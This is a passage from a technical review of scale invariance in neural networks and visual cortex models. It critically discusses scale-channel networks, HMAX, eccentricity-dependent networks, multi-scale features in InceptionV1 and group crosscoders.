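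Suppose all the training digits have size 2. They fit the window in one or two of the copies, and the final layer learns useful weights for the scores from those copies. In the other copies, every training digit is too large or too small. Jansson and Lindeberg point out that the weights for these copies can take almost any value with little effect on the training error. When the network receives a digit of size 4, the informative scores come from a copy whose weights are more or less arbitrary. FovMax and FovAvg avoid this problem because they pool the scores and treat all copies alike.

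This explains, perhaps only in part, why extra copies made FovConc worse, as they add more unconstrained weights. After training on size 4, FovConc classified only 1.3% of size-1 digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Random weights would probably leave it near 10%, so the final layer seems to have learned something systematically wrong for small digits. For example, it might give negative weights to scores from the copies that suit those digits. Jansson and Lindeberg do not discuss this.

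The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because FovConc had three copies and the other designs had 17. Jansson and Lindeberg chose three because FovConc worked best with that number. Their conference paper also gives results for versions with five copies each, all trained on size 2. Averaging its figures for sizes 1 to 4 gives 99.2% for FovAvg, 98.6% for FovMax and 71.6% for FovConc. These three networks have the same foveated copies and convolutional layers and differ only in how they combine the scores, so processing an image at several sizes is not enough for scale generalisation.

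Jansson and Lindeberg replaced one step of the design and retrained the network. Their comparison shows that pooling over copies is enough to recognise digits at new sizes. A standard network has no copies to pool over, so we cannot infer from this result how it handles changes in size.

### Partial views in SWMax

SWMax also pools with a maximum, but it was less accurate than FovMax, especially on large digits. After training on size 1, SWMax was 93.5% accurate at size 4, compared with 99.3% for FovMax.

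Jansson and Lindeberg's explanation is that sliding the network over the whole of every copy exposes it to views that were absent from its training. In a greatly enlarged copy of a large 8, for instance, the window may at one position cover only the upper loop, which resembles a 0. If that view gets a higher score than the complete 8 in a smaller copy, taking the maximum gives the wrong answer. FovMax processes only the centre of each copy, so enlarging the digit moves the same views to other copies.

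The results fit this account, since SWMax's accuracy fell most on digits larger than those in training, where partial views are most common. But SWMax also differed from FovMax in other ways. It had no batch normalisation, because normalisation made it worse, and it needed a lower learning rate. The gap between SWMax and FovMax is therefore weaker evidence about partial views than the gap between FovConc and FovAvg is about pooling.

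### Training on several sizes hides the difference

When the training digits covered all sizes from 1 to 4, every design was at least 98.8% accurate on those sizes. The figure for SWMax is uncertain, because the results by size in the conference paper average only about 96.9%. FovConc was slightly more accurate than FovMax. Testing only on sizes in the training data would therefore not have distinguished a scale-invariant network from an ordinary one.

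The difference between the networks reappears on sizes outside the training range. The ordinary network was 99.09% accurate on sizes 1 to 4 but 73.98% accurate on sizes 4 to 8. FovAvg reached 96.50% on the larger sizes, even though some of those digits are cut off, which affects every network. At size 1/2, where no digits are cut off, the ordinary network was 67.3% accurate and FovAvg 98.8%.

Jansson and Lindeberg tested whether the ordinary network could learn a general rule about size from several training sizes and apply it to new ones. They trained it on digits of sizes 1 to 2, and again on sizes 2 to 4. Training on varied sizes did not improve its accuracy outside the training range in either case.

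FovConc benefited from the variety of sizes because its final layer received informative scores from many copies and could learn suitable weights for them. FovMax and FovAvg gained almost nothing, as one would expect if their design already provides the invariance. When Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the number of training digits but kept the full range of sizes, FovAvg held up best, followed by FovMax. A scale-invariant network can apply what it learns from a small 3 to a large one, so it needs fewer examples.

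### Which copy decides

If FovMax works as intended, larger digits should get their winning score from scale channels that shrink the image more. Jansson and Lindeberg tested this by recording, for each test digit, which scale channel supplied the maximum for the winning class. For FovAvg, they recorded each scale channel's share of the total response. They plotted histograms of these contributions for each digit size.

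In both networks, the deciding copy changed with the size of the digit. Doubling the digit's size shifted the peak of the histogram to copies half as wide, as the proof predicts. The pattern was much the same for networks trained on size 1, 2 or 4.

FovConc's contributions were more spread out and stayed closer to the copies that suited the training size, even when the test digit was a different size. SWMax followed the expected trend over much of the range but largely failed to switch to the right copies for the largest digits, where it also made the most errors.

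The histograms show only a correlation between each network's internal behaviour and its accuracy. Jansson and Lindeberg did not test the link directly by ablating the copy that determines the output for large digits in a trained FovMax. Their experiment with three to nine copies comes close to such a test, but they trained each of those networks separately.

The histograms also showed that FovMax chose the copy at the image's original size slightly too often for small digits. Jansson and Lindeberg suggest that this copy is sharper than its neighbours because it needs no resizing, which blurs an image a little. FovAvg showed hardly any such preference.

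### A harder test on photographs

The digits suit this method unusually well because they are centred and remain legible when small. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained on the original photographs and tested on versions resized by factors from 1/2 to 2. The ordinary network was identical to the one inside each scale channel, so the comparison is cleaner than the one with digits.

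| Size of test photographs | Ordinary CNN | FovMax and FovAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Half | about 40% | above 70% |
| Double | about 30% | about 50% |

The gain is large, but accuracy still varies considerably with size. Jansson and Lindeberg attribute this variation to lost detail and cropped edges, which are especially serious here because the photographs are small and tightly framed. They also had to fill the border around shrunken photographs with mirrored content, which creates patterns that were not in the scene.

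All of this is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much of the loss in accuracy was unavoidable. Some of the loss could come from the scale-channel design itself, for instance because it pools over scores for badly fitting views of cluttered scenes. Training and testing a network on photographs doubled in size would give an estimate of the best achievable accuracy.

On these photographs, FovConc did clearly better than the ordinary network, probably because CIFAR-10 contains objects such as frogs and trucks at somewhat different sizes, which gave FovConc's final layer some training on neighbouring copies. It still did worse than FovMax and FovAvg at sizes far from the original.

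Jansson and Lindeberg do not expect a single scale-channel network to handle every object size. Objects in natural scenes can vary in size by a factor of 100 or more, and a very distant object shows so little detail that recognising it may require a different strategy.

### Resizing the filters instead

A network can also apply each filter at several sizes to a single copy of the image, like the pair of spot detectors described earlier. This is exactly equivalent to resizing the image only if the image is continuous. On a grid of pixels, a filter three pixels wide has no exact version 1.4 times as wide.

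Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, avoid this problem by enlarging filters only in steps of two. They spread a filter's weights apart so that they fall on every second pixel, then every fourth, and so on. The enlarged filter skips the pixels in between, so they blur the image first, which mixes the skipped pixels into their neighbours. For a filter $\psi$ that reads one level of blur at a time, the response at level $k$ and position $z$ is

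$$r_k(z) = \sum_{y} \psi(y)\, f_k(2^k y + z)$$

where $f_k$ is the image at blur level $k$. All levels use the same weights $\psi$. When the image shrinks by half, the responses move from one level to the next.

This method handles only shrinking, since enlarging an image cannot restore lost detail. It also has the same difficulty as a scale-channel network at the ends of the range. Worrall and Welling used four levels, and a filter that combines neighbouring levels has no input beyond the last one. To reduce this problem, they limited filters to at most two levels and alternated these with filters that span only one.

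The dips in FovMax's accuracy showed that steps of two are coarse. The steerable networks of Sosnovik and colleagues allow any step. They build each filter as a weighted sum of fixed, smooth patterns, which they compute in advance at every size. Training adjusts only the weights, which are the same at every size. With digit images 28 pixels wide, one version trained as fast as an ordinary network, at 3.8 seconds per pass through the data. Methods that resized images or filters by interpolation took at least 13.5 seconds. Later work combines similar shared filters, made from Gaussian derivatives, with residual connections.

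Pooling over sizes helps in these networks too. On STL-10, a set of photographs 96 pixels wide with relatively few labelled examples, an ordinary network had an error rate of 11.48%, and a scale-equivariant network with the same number of weights had 10.83%. When Sosnovik and colleagues also took the maximum over sizes at several intermediate layers, the error fell to 8.51%. A version whose filters combined neighbouring sizes had an error rate of 14.08%, which they attribute to the cut-off at the ends of the range of sizes.

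These are error rates on photographs at their usual sizes, so they show better general accuracy, not scale generalisation. The digit benchmark in the same study, MNIST-scale, does not test scale generalisation either, because its training and test digits both have sizes drawn at random between 0.3 and 1 times the original.

*How to Transform Kernels for Scale-Convolutions*, a follow-up by Sosnovik, Moskalev and Smeulders, tested whether more exact equivariance makes a network more accurate. They used exact enlargements of the filters where the pixel grid allows them and calculated the best approximations elsewhere. The equivariance error, which measures how far a layer departs from exact scale equivariance, was 0.004, compared with 0.107 in the best steerable network. The error rate on MNIST-scale fell from 1.68% to 1.52%.

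They report that equivariance error correlates with classification error, but they compared only five versions. Among the four steerable ones, the version with the largest equivariance error (0.200) misclassified fewer digits than one with an error of 0.170 (1.74% against 1.88%). Worrall and Welling's method has an equivariance error of zero for the steps of two that it permits, yet it misclassified 1.97%, nearly as many as an ordinary network (2.02%). The coarse steps may be the cause, since the sizes in MNIST-scale vary continuously and a filter that is exact at sizes 1 and 2 can still fit a digit of size 1.4 badly.

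## Pooling over sizes in models of the visual cortex

In 1999, Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio proposed HMAX, the older model that takes a maximum over sizes, to explain recordings from monkeys. Earlier experimenters had trained monkeys to recognise shapes like bent paperclips, each shown at a single size. Some neurons in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, responded to one paperclip much more than to others, even when it was about half or twice its training size. The monkeys had never seen the paperclip at those sizes, so the neurons could not have learned each size separately.

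IT neurons vary in how much change in size they tolerate. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* cites a study in which about 20% of neurons in the front part of IT responded over more than a sixteenfold range of sizes, while about 40% responded over less than a fourfold range.

### Templates and maxima

HMAX alternates two types of layer, named after the simple and complex cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual processing in the cortex begins. Each unit in a simple layer has a template and responds more strongly the better its input matches it. Each unit in a complex layer takes the maximum response of several simple units that have the same template but differ in position or size.

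*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) describes the sequence of layers. The first simple layer, S1, detects edges of several orientations and sizes. Each unit in the first complex layer, C1, takes the maximum over nearby positions and adjacent sizes. S2 units combine the outputs of C1 units with different orientations to detect more complicated shapes, and C2 units take the maximum over all positions and sizes.

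Suppose three S1 units, with templates 2, 3 and 4 pixels wide, respond to a vertical bar at the same spot. The table gives invented responses and their maximum and sum.

| Image | 2-pixel template | 3-pixel template | 4-pixel template | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar 2 pixels wide | 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Bar 3 pixels wide | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Bar 4 pixels wide | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
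| Texture with no clear bar | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

A C1 unit that takes the maximum gives 9 for all three bars and 6 for the texture. The sum changes with the width of the bar and is highest for the texture. Riesenhuber and Poggio preferred the maximum for similar reasons. They added that a growing object excites more detectors, so a sum would grow with it. They accepted a weighted sum in the final stages, where each detector is specific enough to respond to only one pattern.

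Taking a maximum over sizes discards information about which size produced it. If C1 pooled over every size, an S2 template for the letter T could match a thin upright under a thick crossbar just as well as a properly proportioned T. Pooling over only a few neighbouring sizes limits such errors. Scale-channel networks avoid them by processing each size separately until the final scores.

Riesenhuber and Poggio tuned 21 model units to one paperclip each, at one size. On average, a unit responded more to its own paperclip than to any of 60 others over a 4.3-fold range of sizes, close to the fourfold range in the monkeys. However, the widths of the model's S1 filters also span about a 4.1-fold range, so the agreement may mostly reflect the choice of filters.

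### Human recognition after one exposure

Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, tested people on Korean letters they had never learned, so that they would not already have seen the shapes at many sizes. The researchers flashed one letter for 33 milliseconds at the centre of gaze. Two seconds later they flashed either the same letter or a similar-looking one, and the participant had to say whether the two matched.

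The letters spanned 0.5, 2 or 5 degrees of visual angle. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was above 85% both when the size stayed the same and when it changed fourfold in either direction. In the experiment with tenfold changes, it was above 83% in every condition. Changing the size had no statistically significant effect in either experiment. Three native Koreans scored above 92% throughout.

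The evidence for strong tolerance is good, but the experiment could have missed a modest drop. It had ten non-Korean participants and 27 pairs of letters, so each person did about nine trials per condition. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* provides broader support, listing many visual tasks, including reading and object identification, that are fully or partly scale invariant as long as the eye can resolve the detail.

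People were less tolerant of changes in position. Han and colleagues found that accuracy for half-degree letters dropped significantly when the second letter appeared one degree from the centre of gaze. For two-degree letters, accuracy was still high at seven degrees.

### Networks with a fovea

Eccentricity-dependent networks are designed to reproduce both findings (eccentricity is the distance from the centre of gaze). Like the foveated scale-channel networks, they apply shared weights to several centred crops of one image. The network in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* uses ten crops, each 1.5 times as wide as the one before, and max-pools over them in the last layer.

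Han and colleagues trained this network and an ordinary convolutional network, which had the same layers but only one crop, on handwritten digits of varied sizes and positions. They then gave both networks the Korean-letter task, counting two letters as the same if a network's responses to them correlated above a threshold. The eccentricity-dependent network was accurate across changes in size. The ordinary network did better than chance but significantly worse than people or the other network, even though it recognised digits at all the training sizes. Most of the size tolerance it had learned for digits did not transfer to new letters.

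The match with human data is less impressive than it looks, because the team tried several pooling schemes, reported the one that fitted people best, and chose the threshold separately for each condition to maximise accuracy. The biology is also in some doubt. *Spatial Frequency Tuning in Early Visual Cortex is Not Scale Invariant* (Klimova, Wiecek and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common assumption that V1 cells with larger receptive fields prefer proportionally coarser patterns, as they would if V1 contained enlarged copies of the same detector.

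It is also unclear where in the hierarchy the pooling should happen. *Eccentricity Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Roig and colleagues, 2017) compared two versions of a network that takes crops of seven sizes. One pooled over all seven sizes in its first layer. The other reduced the seven sizes to six, four, two and one over four layers. After training on centred digits of one size, the gradual version was at least 70% accurate over about a fourfold range of sizes. The early-pooling version did almost as well, while an ordinary network did not generalise to other sizes.

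The two versions performed differently when other digits were placed nearby. People struggle to recognise a shape away from the centre of gaze if other shapes are too close to it, roughly within half its distance from the centre. The early-pooling network showed a similar pattern, whereas the gradual one performed poorly on the task. Testing with isolated digits of different sizes would not have revealed this difference, so networks can be similarly robust to changes in scale even if they build invariance in different ways.

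The brain may not pool early, though. Han and colleagues cite research suggesting that human vision builds invariance in stages across several visual areas. They acknowledge that their network may differ from the brain because it pools only in the last layer.

### HMAX with learned filters

The original HMAX used fixed edge filters and was much less accurate on photographs than modern networks. In *HMAX Strikes Back*, a conference talk from August 2024, Pant, Rodriguez and colleagues made the filters trainable and applied them to resized copies of the image. During training, they also penalised differences between the network's outputs for two sizes of the same image.

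On handwritten digits, both the original HMAX and the trainable version generalised to sizes absent from the training data. The ordinary networks ResNet50 and VGG-16, trained on sizes 1 to 4, became much less accurate outside that range. Since the original HMAX succeeded without the new penalty, its pooling probably explains much of the result. ResNet50 lost accuracy even though it has residual connections, so such connections do not guarantee scale generalisation.

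When Pant and colleagues trained the ordinary networks on all digit sizes from 1/2 to 8, the networks did well on digits but still fell short on the Korean letters. The team concludes that such networks learn a separate representation of each object at each size. This is plausible, but they did not examine the networks' internal units to confirm it.

The same group at Brown University has since scaled HMAX up to ImageNet. Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond neural predictivity*, describe the results in an undated manuscript that cites papers from 2025. There seems to be no published version. Their HMAX has residual connections and receives four copies of each image, from 0.71 to 1.19 times a base width of 322 pixels. Its intermediate layers pool over neighbouring sizes with a weighted average:

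$$\text{pooled} = \sum_\sigma \alpha_\sigma F_\sigma, \qquad \alpha_\sigma = \frac{e^{s_\sigma}}{\sum_{\sigma'} e^{s_{\sigma'}}}$$

Here $F_\sigma$ is the set of features from the copy at size $\sigma$, and $s_\sigma$ is a score that the network learns to compute from them. If one score is much higher than the others, the average is almost identical to that copy's features, so it acts like a choice of the best size. Unlike a maximum over individual responses, the average gives all the features in a copy the same weight. The last pooling step in the main pathway takes a true maximum.

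The comparison networks were pretrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Three of the tests produced results that the manuscript gives only as graphs:

- On ImageNet photographs resized to seven widths from 160 to 454 pixels, the convolutional networks lost accuracy away from the reference size, while HMAX remained stable.
- On the Korean letters, HMAX matched human performance across changes in size and the convolutional networks did not.
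- The team fitted a linear formula that predicts the responses of monkey IT neurons from a network's activity, using objects at one size. They then tested it on objects 0.75 to 1.35 times as large. The predictions stayed accurate for HMAX but became worse for the convolutional networks, although standard tests had rated both about equally.

The fourth test concerns V4, an area between V1 and IT. Some V4 neurons in macaques respond to a particular curve in an object's outline, and the curve they prefer grows or shrinks with the object. Rodríguez and colleagues presented similar shapes to the networks at 0.4 to 1 times full size and measured how steeply each unit's response changed with size. A lower median slope means more invariance to size. They also tested whether each network's distribution of slopes differed from that of the V4 neurons.

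| Network | Median slope | Difference from V4 (χ²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAX (layer C2) | 0.080 | 8.58 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/16 (best layer) | 0.156 | 51.37 | below 0.001 |
| AlexNet (best layer) | 0.609 | 26.76 | 0.0004 |
| ResNet-18 (best layer) | 0.754 | 31.82 | below 0.001 |

Every model except HMAX differed significantly from the V4 neurons. The transformer's distribution was the least like V4's, but its median was far closer to HMAX's than to those of the convolutional networks, even though the transformer has no built-in pooling over sizes. A response that is stable across sizes therefore does not show which mechanism produced it. The high median for ResNet-18 is also compatible with a minority of its channels being scale-invariant, and André Longon's account of that network requires no more than that.

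### An uneven comparison

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that networks with similar accuracy and similar predictions of brain activity can build invariance differently. Their tests show that the networks behave differently, but do not establish that pooling over sizes is the reason, because the networks also differ in several other ways.

HMAX is described as trained at a single size, which is true of the images it learned to classify. But its training also penalised differences in features between resized copies of an image, at 0.49 to 2 times the base size. The seven test widths, at 0.50 to 1.41 times the base, all fall within that range, so the photograph test isn't a strict test of scale generalisation. The pretrained networks were trained with the usual variation in object size but without this penalty.

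The test images also differed, because HMAX takes inputs 322 pixels wide and the other networks take inputs 224 pixels wide. When a square photograph is enlarged to 454 pixels, the other networks are at a disadvantage because they receive only the middle 49% of the photograph's width, while HMAX receives 71%. At 160 pixels, HMAX is at a disadvantage because the photograph spans half the width of its input and 71% of theirs.

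For the Korean letters, the team used the best-performing layer of each network, and only one of its feature maps if the layer returned several. In HMAX this layer was S2, which comes before the second round of pooling over sizes, so the human-like result does not depend on pooling through the whole hierarchy. HMAX has 129 million weights, compared with 12 million in ResNet-18. The results come from a single training run.

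Training the same HMAX model without pooling over sizes would show how much the pooling contributes. Training a ResNet-18 with the consistency penalty would show how much the penalty achieves by itself.

A study cited in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) supports the warning about similar scores. It found that very different architectures matched brain activity about equally well, and that the variety of the training images had the most consistent influence on the match. A good match to the brain is therefore weak evidence that a network builds invariance the way the brain does.

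### Connections that skip a visual area

In the macaque visual cortex, some connections skip intermediate areas and run directly from V1 and V2 to V4 and to TEO, the rear part of IT. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, conjectures that these bypass connections build scale invariance, as residual connections appear to do in ResNet18. The bypass connections would carry the response to a small version of a feature from an early area, where receptive fields are small, and the longer route would supply the response to a large version. A neuron in the later area that combined the two would respond to the feature at both sizes.

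A residual connection adds its two inputs, so the objection to sums in HMAX applies here too. Adding works if each input is specific to the feature, but if they are not, a texture that weakly excites both could produce a strong response. Rodríguez and colleagues cite recordings from complex cells in the cat's V1 that fit a maximum-like rule better suited to HMAX. However, those cells are at an early stage, and the rule may differ where bypass connections arrive.

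The Brown HMAX uses a bypass to carry high-resolution features from C1 to the final classifier. It pools over sizes in both the bypass and the main pathway, so its tolerance of size does not rely on pairing a small feature from one route with a large feature from the other.

Longon predicts that scale-invariant neurons late in the pathway respond sooner to small objects than to large ones, because signals that skip an area should arrive earlier. HMAX gives no obvious reason for such a delay, since signals about every size pass through the same stages.

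Longon does not test the prediction, and general findings about timing cannot settle it. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* cites evidence that scale-invariant properties appear 100 to 300 milliseconds after the image. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to measure the timing for each object size in individual neurons. Even then, a large object may excite more early neurons and so produce a stronger and faster response, which could mask the predicted delay. The experimenter would therefore need to compare small and large objects that excite the neuron equally strongly.

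Temporarily silencing V4, the intermediate area, would be a more direct test. If a neuron in TEO receives small features straight from V2 and large ones through V4, this should weaken its response to large objects much more than to small ones.

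## InceptionV1: the same feature detected at several sizes

After ordinary training on ImageNet, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has small and large detectors for some of the same shapes. Its design doesn't require this, unlike the designs of HMAX and scale-channel networks, which apply the same detectors at several sizes. InceptionV1 also runs filters of several widths side by side, but these probably don't account for the small and large detectors, because those are mostly in different layers.

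*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. Seven versions of it combined won that year's ImageNet competition. The correct class was missing from their top five predictions for 6.67% of the images.

### Four parallel paths

The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers and continues with nine *Inception modules*. Each module sends its input along four paths:

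- 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position
- 3×3 filters
- 5×5 filters
- max pooling over 3×3 neighbouring positions, followed by 1×1 filters

Extra 1×1 filters before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters reduce the number of channels to save computation. The module then joins the outputs of its four paths into one list of channels. In the first module, mixed3a, the paths contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, and the next module takes all 256 as input.

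Szegedy and colleagues justify the design mainly by its efficient use of computing power. They add that it fits the intuition that a network should process visual information at various scales and then combine the results. They compare Inception to an HMAX-family model of the visual cortex, which uses fixed filters of several sizes, whereas Inception learns all its filters. A *GoogLeNet poster* makes a stronger claim, that the 3×3 and 5×5 filters deal with different scales and that max pooling introduces invariance. However, this pooling is over positions, not sizes.

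Inception also differs from HMAX in that its 5×5 filters need not be enlarged copies of its 3×3 filters, so the two sizes may detect unrelated features. The module keeps their outputs separate, as FovConc did, and later layers learn how to combine them.

The parallel filters also cover a fairly narrow range of sizes, about twofold. By the formula for receptive fields, a unit in mixed3a has a field 27 pixels wide on the 1×1 path, 43 on the 3×3 path and 59 on the 5×5 path. Receptive fields grow much more with depth, from a maximum width of 19 pixels in the last ordinary convolutional layer to 171 in mixed4a, three modules later.

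Szegedy and colleagues call it "questionable" whether the network's quality comes from its design principles. For example, they expected later modules to need a larger share of 3×3 and 5×5 filters, but the paths with those filters supply 62.5% of the channels in the first module and 50% in the last. They also did not test the network on objects of controlled size.

In the competition, the InceptionV1 team also handled differences in size outside the network. They resized each photograph to four sizes, with the shorter side between 256 and 352 pixels, took 144 crops in total and averaged the network's outputs. For a single network, this lowered the error rate from 10.07% to 7.89%. The crops differed in position as well as size, so it is unclear how much the resizing contributed. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum over crops.

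### Building circles from curves

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of the trained network's channels, which it calls neurons, detect rotated, mirrored, recoloured or resized versions of the same feature. In mixed3b, for instance, ten channels detect curves at different orientations. When a curve in the image rotates, the response passes from one channel to the next, which makes the group equivariant to rotation.

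Resized copies are also common, but Olah and colleagues note that they usually appear in different layers. Their main example is circle detectors, which are small in early layers and large in later ones. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families and lists a single "very tiny" circle detector in conv2d2, the layer just before mixed3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes another example, fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The overview lists four larger versions of these in mixed4a.

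The weights show how the network builds the circle detectors. If one layer detects curves at several orientations, a circle detector in the next layer has positive weights for arches (∩) at the top of its filter, cups (∪) at the bottom, and the matching curves at the left and right. A circle matches all of these weights, while a wavy line matches only some. If the arches and cups swap places, the filter detects an *evolute*, a group of curves that face away from the middle.

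Olah and colleagues show this pattern of weights at three successive depths. The last two columns below follow from the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give.

| Curves in | Shape built in the next layer | Distance between neighbouring inputs (pixels) | Widest receptive field of the new layer (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small circle (mixed3a) | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3a | Medium evolute (mixed3b) | 8 | 91 |
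| mixed3b | Large circle and large evolute (mixed4a) | 16 | 171 |

The network halves its resolution between mixed3b and mixed4a, so the same arrangement of weights covers twice the distance in the image. The curves it combines are also larger. If a small circle in the image doubles in size, its arcs become too wide and too far apart for the detector in mixed3a, and a detector in a later layer should respond instead. This would be scale equivariance spread over several layers rather than contained in one.

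However, the copies differ in more than size. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that the curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b do not. By mixed4a, some apparent curve detectors are better described as detectors of particular objects. One responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### The paths specialise by kind of feature

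Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related channels in mixed3b, including the circles and spirals, are on the 5×5 path, which has only 96 of the module's 480 channels. They put the probability of this arising by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine detectors that contrast black-and-white with colour are also on the 5×5 path. If the parallel filters existed to detect each feature at several sizes, one would instead expect small curves on a module's 3×3 path and larger ones on its 5×5 path.

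A wide filter may suit curves better. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched only one path per module for a similar reason, that features probably form where the filter size is most useful. But filter width cannot fully explain the pattern. Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at a similar scale, yet the 5×5 path in mixed3a has no curve detectors. They suggest that a path specialises through feedback during training, because its later filters tend to learn features that can be built from the outputs of its earlier filters. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports specialised paths in the next five modules too.

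So the circle detectors are poor evidence for the Inception module's multi-scale rationale. Receptive fields also widen with depth in a plain stack of 3×3 filters with pooling between them, so that network could also develop detectors for small circles in early layers and large circles in later ones. To test the rationale, one would train a version of InceptionV1 with only 3×3 filters and the same computing budget, then compare the two networks' accuracy on objects of different sizes.

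### Do any circuits merge sizes?

A scale-invariant circle detector would respond to both small and large circles. Olah and colleagues describe several circuits that turn equivariant features into invariant ones, but none combines sizes. Some combine edges, curves or colour contrasts at different orientations. Another combines dog heads facing left with dog heads facing right, and a line detector combines colour contrasts of all hues. The curve-to-circle circuit also combines orientations, but its outputs for small and large circles remain separate.

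To merge sizes, a circuit would need to carry the small-circle response forward to the layer that contains the large-circle response. ResNet18 can add the two directly through its residual connections, but InceptionV1 has no such connections. It could instead use its 1×1 filters, since a filter with a weight of 1 for one channel and 0 for the others copies that channel unchanged. However, the network would have to learn that copy in every module along the way.

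The closest thing to such a circuit detects curves. Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves of varying radius and orientation and measured how individual channels in mixed3b responded. The channels were selective for orientation but responded to a wide range of radii. The researchers think this range comes partly from channels in conv2d2 that respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius.

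Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later built curve detectors by hand in *Curve Circuits*, using the main patterns they had found in the trained weights. These detectors responded much like the originals over a range of radii and orientations, so the account of how the network detects curves is probably broadly right.

Tolerating different radii is still a weaker property than scale invariance. A curve with a very large radius is almost a straight edge, and the same channels respond partly to edges at the right orientation. They may therefore tolerate different radii as much because they are loosely selective for shape as because they combine small and large curves. Tiny changes in curvature also sometimes altered their responses dramatically.

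Olah and colleagues chose their circuits as clear illustrations, so the fact that none of them merges detectors for different sizes is only weak evidence that InceptionV1 has no such circuit.

### Resizing tests that are still missing

The evidence for resized copies comes mainly from feature visualisations and weights. A visualisation shows what excites a channel most strongly, and the weights show which earlier channels drive it. Together they are good evidence that the network contains small and large circle detectors. They do not show how the detectors respond when a real object grows, or whether recognising the object depends on them.

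Rotation has been tested more thoroughly than size. Cammarata and colleagues rotated images that activated one curve detector and found that detectors for neighbouring orientations responded instead, as expected. Olah and colleagues also trained a new network designed so that half the channels had 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very poorly, but it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1, as they had predicted. They report no comparable tests for size.

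An experimenter could take images that excite the small-circle detector in mixed3a, enlarge them step by step, and check whether its response fades as the medium- and large-circle detectors begin to respond. If so, this would establish scale equivariance, but it would not show what role that equivariance plays in recognition.

Ablation could test that role. Many of the images that most strongly activated one curve detector in mixed3b showed clocks, so photographs of clocks at controlled sizes would be reasonable test images. If the circle detectors play that role, removing the large-circle detectors should reduce accuracy mainly on large clocks, and removing the small-circle detectors mainly on small ones. Removing other channels from the same layers would again serve as a control. Even a clear result would not show that any single channel is scale-invariant.

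### Group crosscoders

Inspecting channels one at a time can also miss features. Many researchers think networks use combinations of channels to represent more features than they have channels, which is called *superposition*. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to recover such features. It learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton used one to find many curve detectors in InceptionV1 that the earlier search had missed.

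A *crosscoder*, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, learns one shared set of features from several layers together. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, adapts the idea to transformed versions of one image. The method takes the activity $\mathbf{x}_0$ at one point of the original image and predicts the activity at the matching point in every transformed version:

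$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the biases to reduce the squared prediction error, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Gorton applied the method to mixed3b with 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. That gives 32 versions of each image, so the method predicts 32 blocks of 480 values. Each feature therefore has its own 32 blocks, which record how it appears in every version. If one curve feature is a copy of another rotated by 45 degrees, moving its blocks along by two steps of 22.5 degrees makes the two match. Gorton scores each pair of features by their best match over all 32 rearrangements:

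$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\; g(\mathbf{d}_j)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the full set of blocks for feature $i$, $g$ is one of the rearrangements, and the cosine is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions.

Grouping features by this score largely reproduced the families that Olah and colleagues had assembled by hand, and separated them more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. Comparing the blocks within a single feature also showed its symmetries. A line feature looked the same after half a turn, while a curve feature looked the same only after a full turn.

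Gorton tested only rotations and reflections, and mentions scaling as a possible extension. Longon suggests adapting the method to look for small and large features that ResNet18 adds together. The method would need changes because sixteen rotations return an image to where it started, but repeated enlargement never does. Features at the ends of the size range would therefore have blocks with no counterpart. In InceptionV1, the small and large copies are also mostly in different layers, whereas Gorton's version uses only one layer, so the adapted method would have to cover several layers and image sizes together.

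## Where ImageNet-trained networks lose information about size

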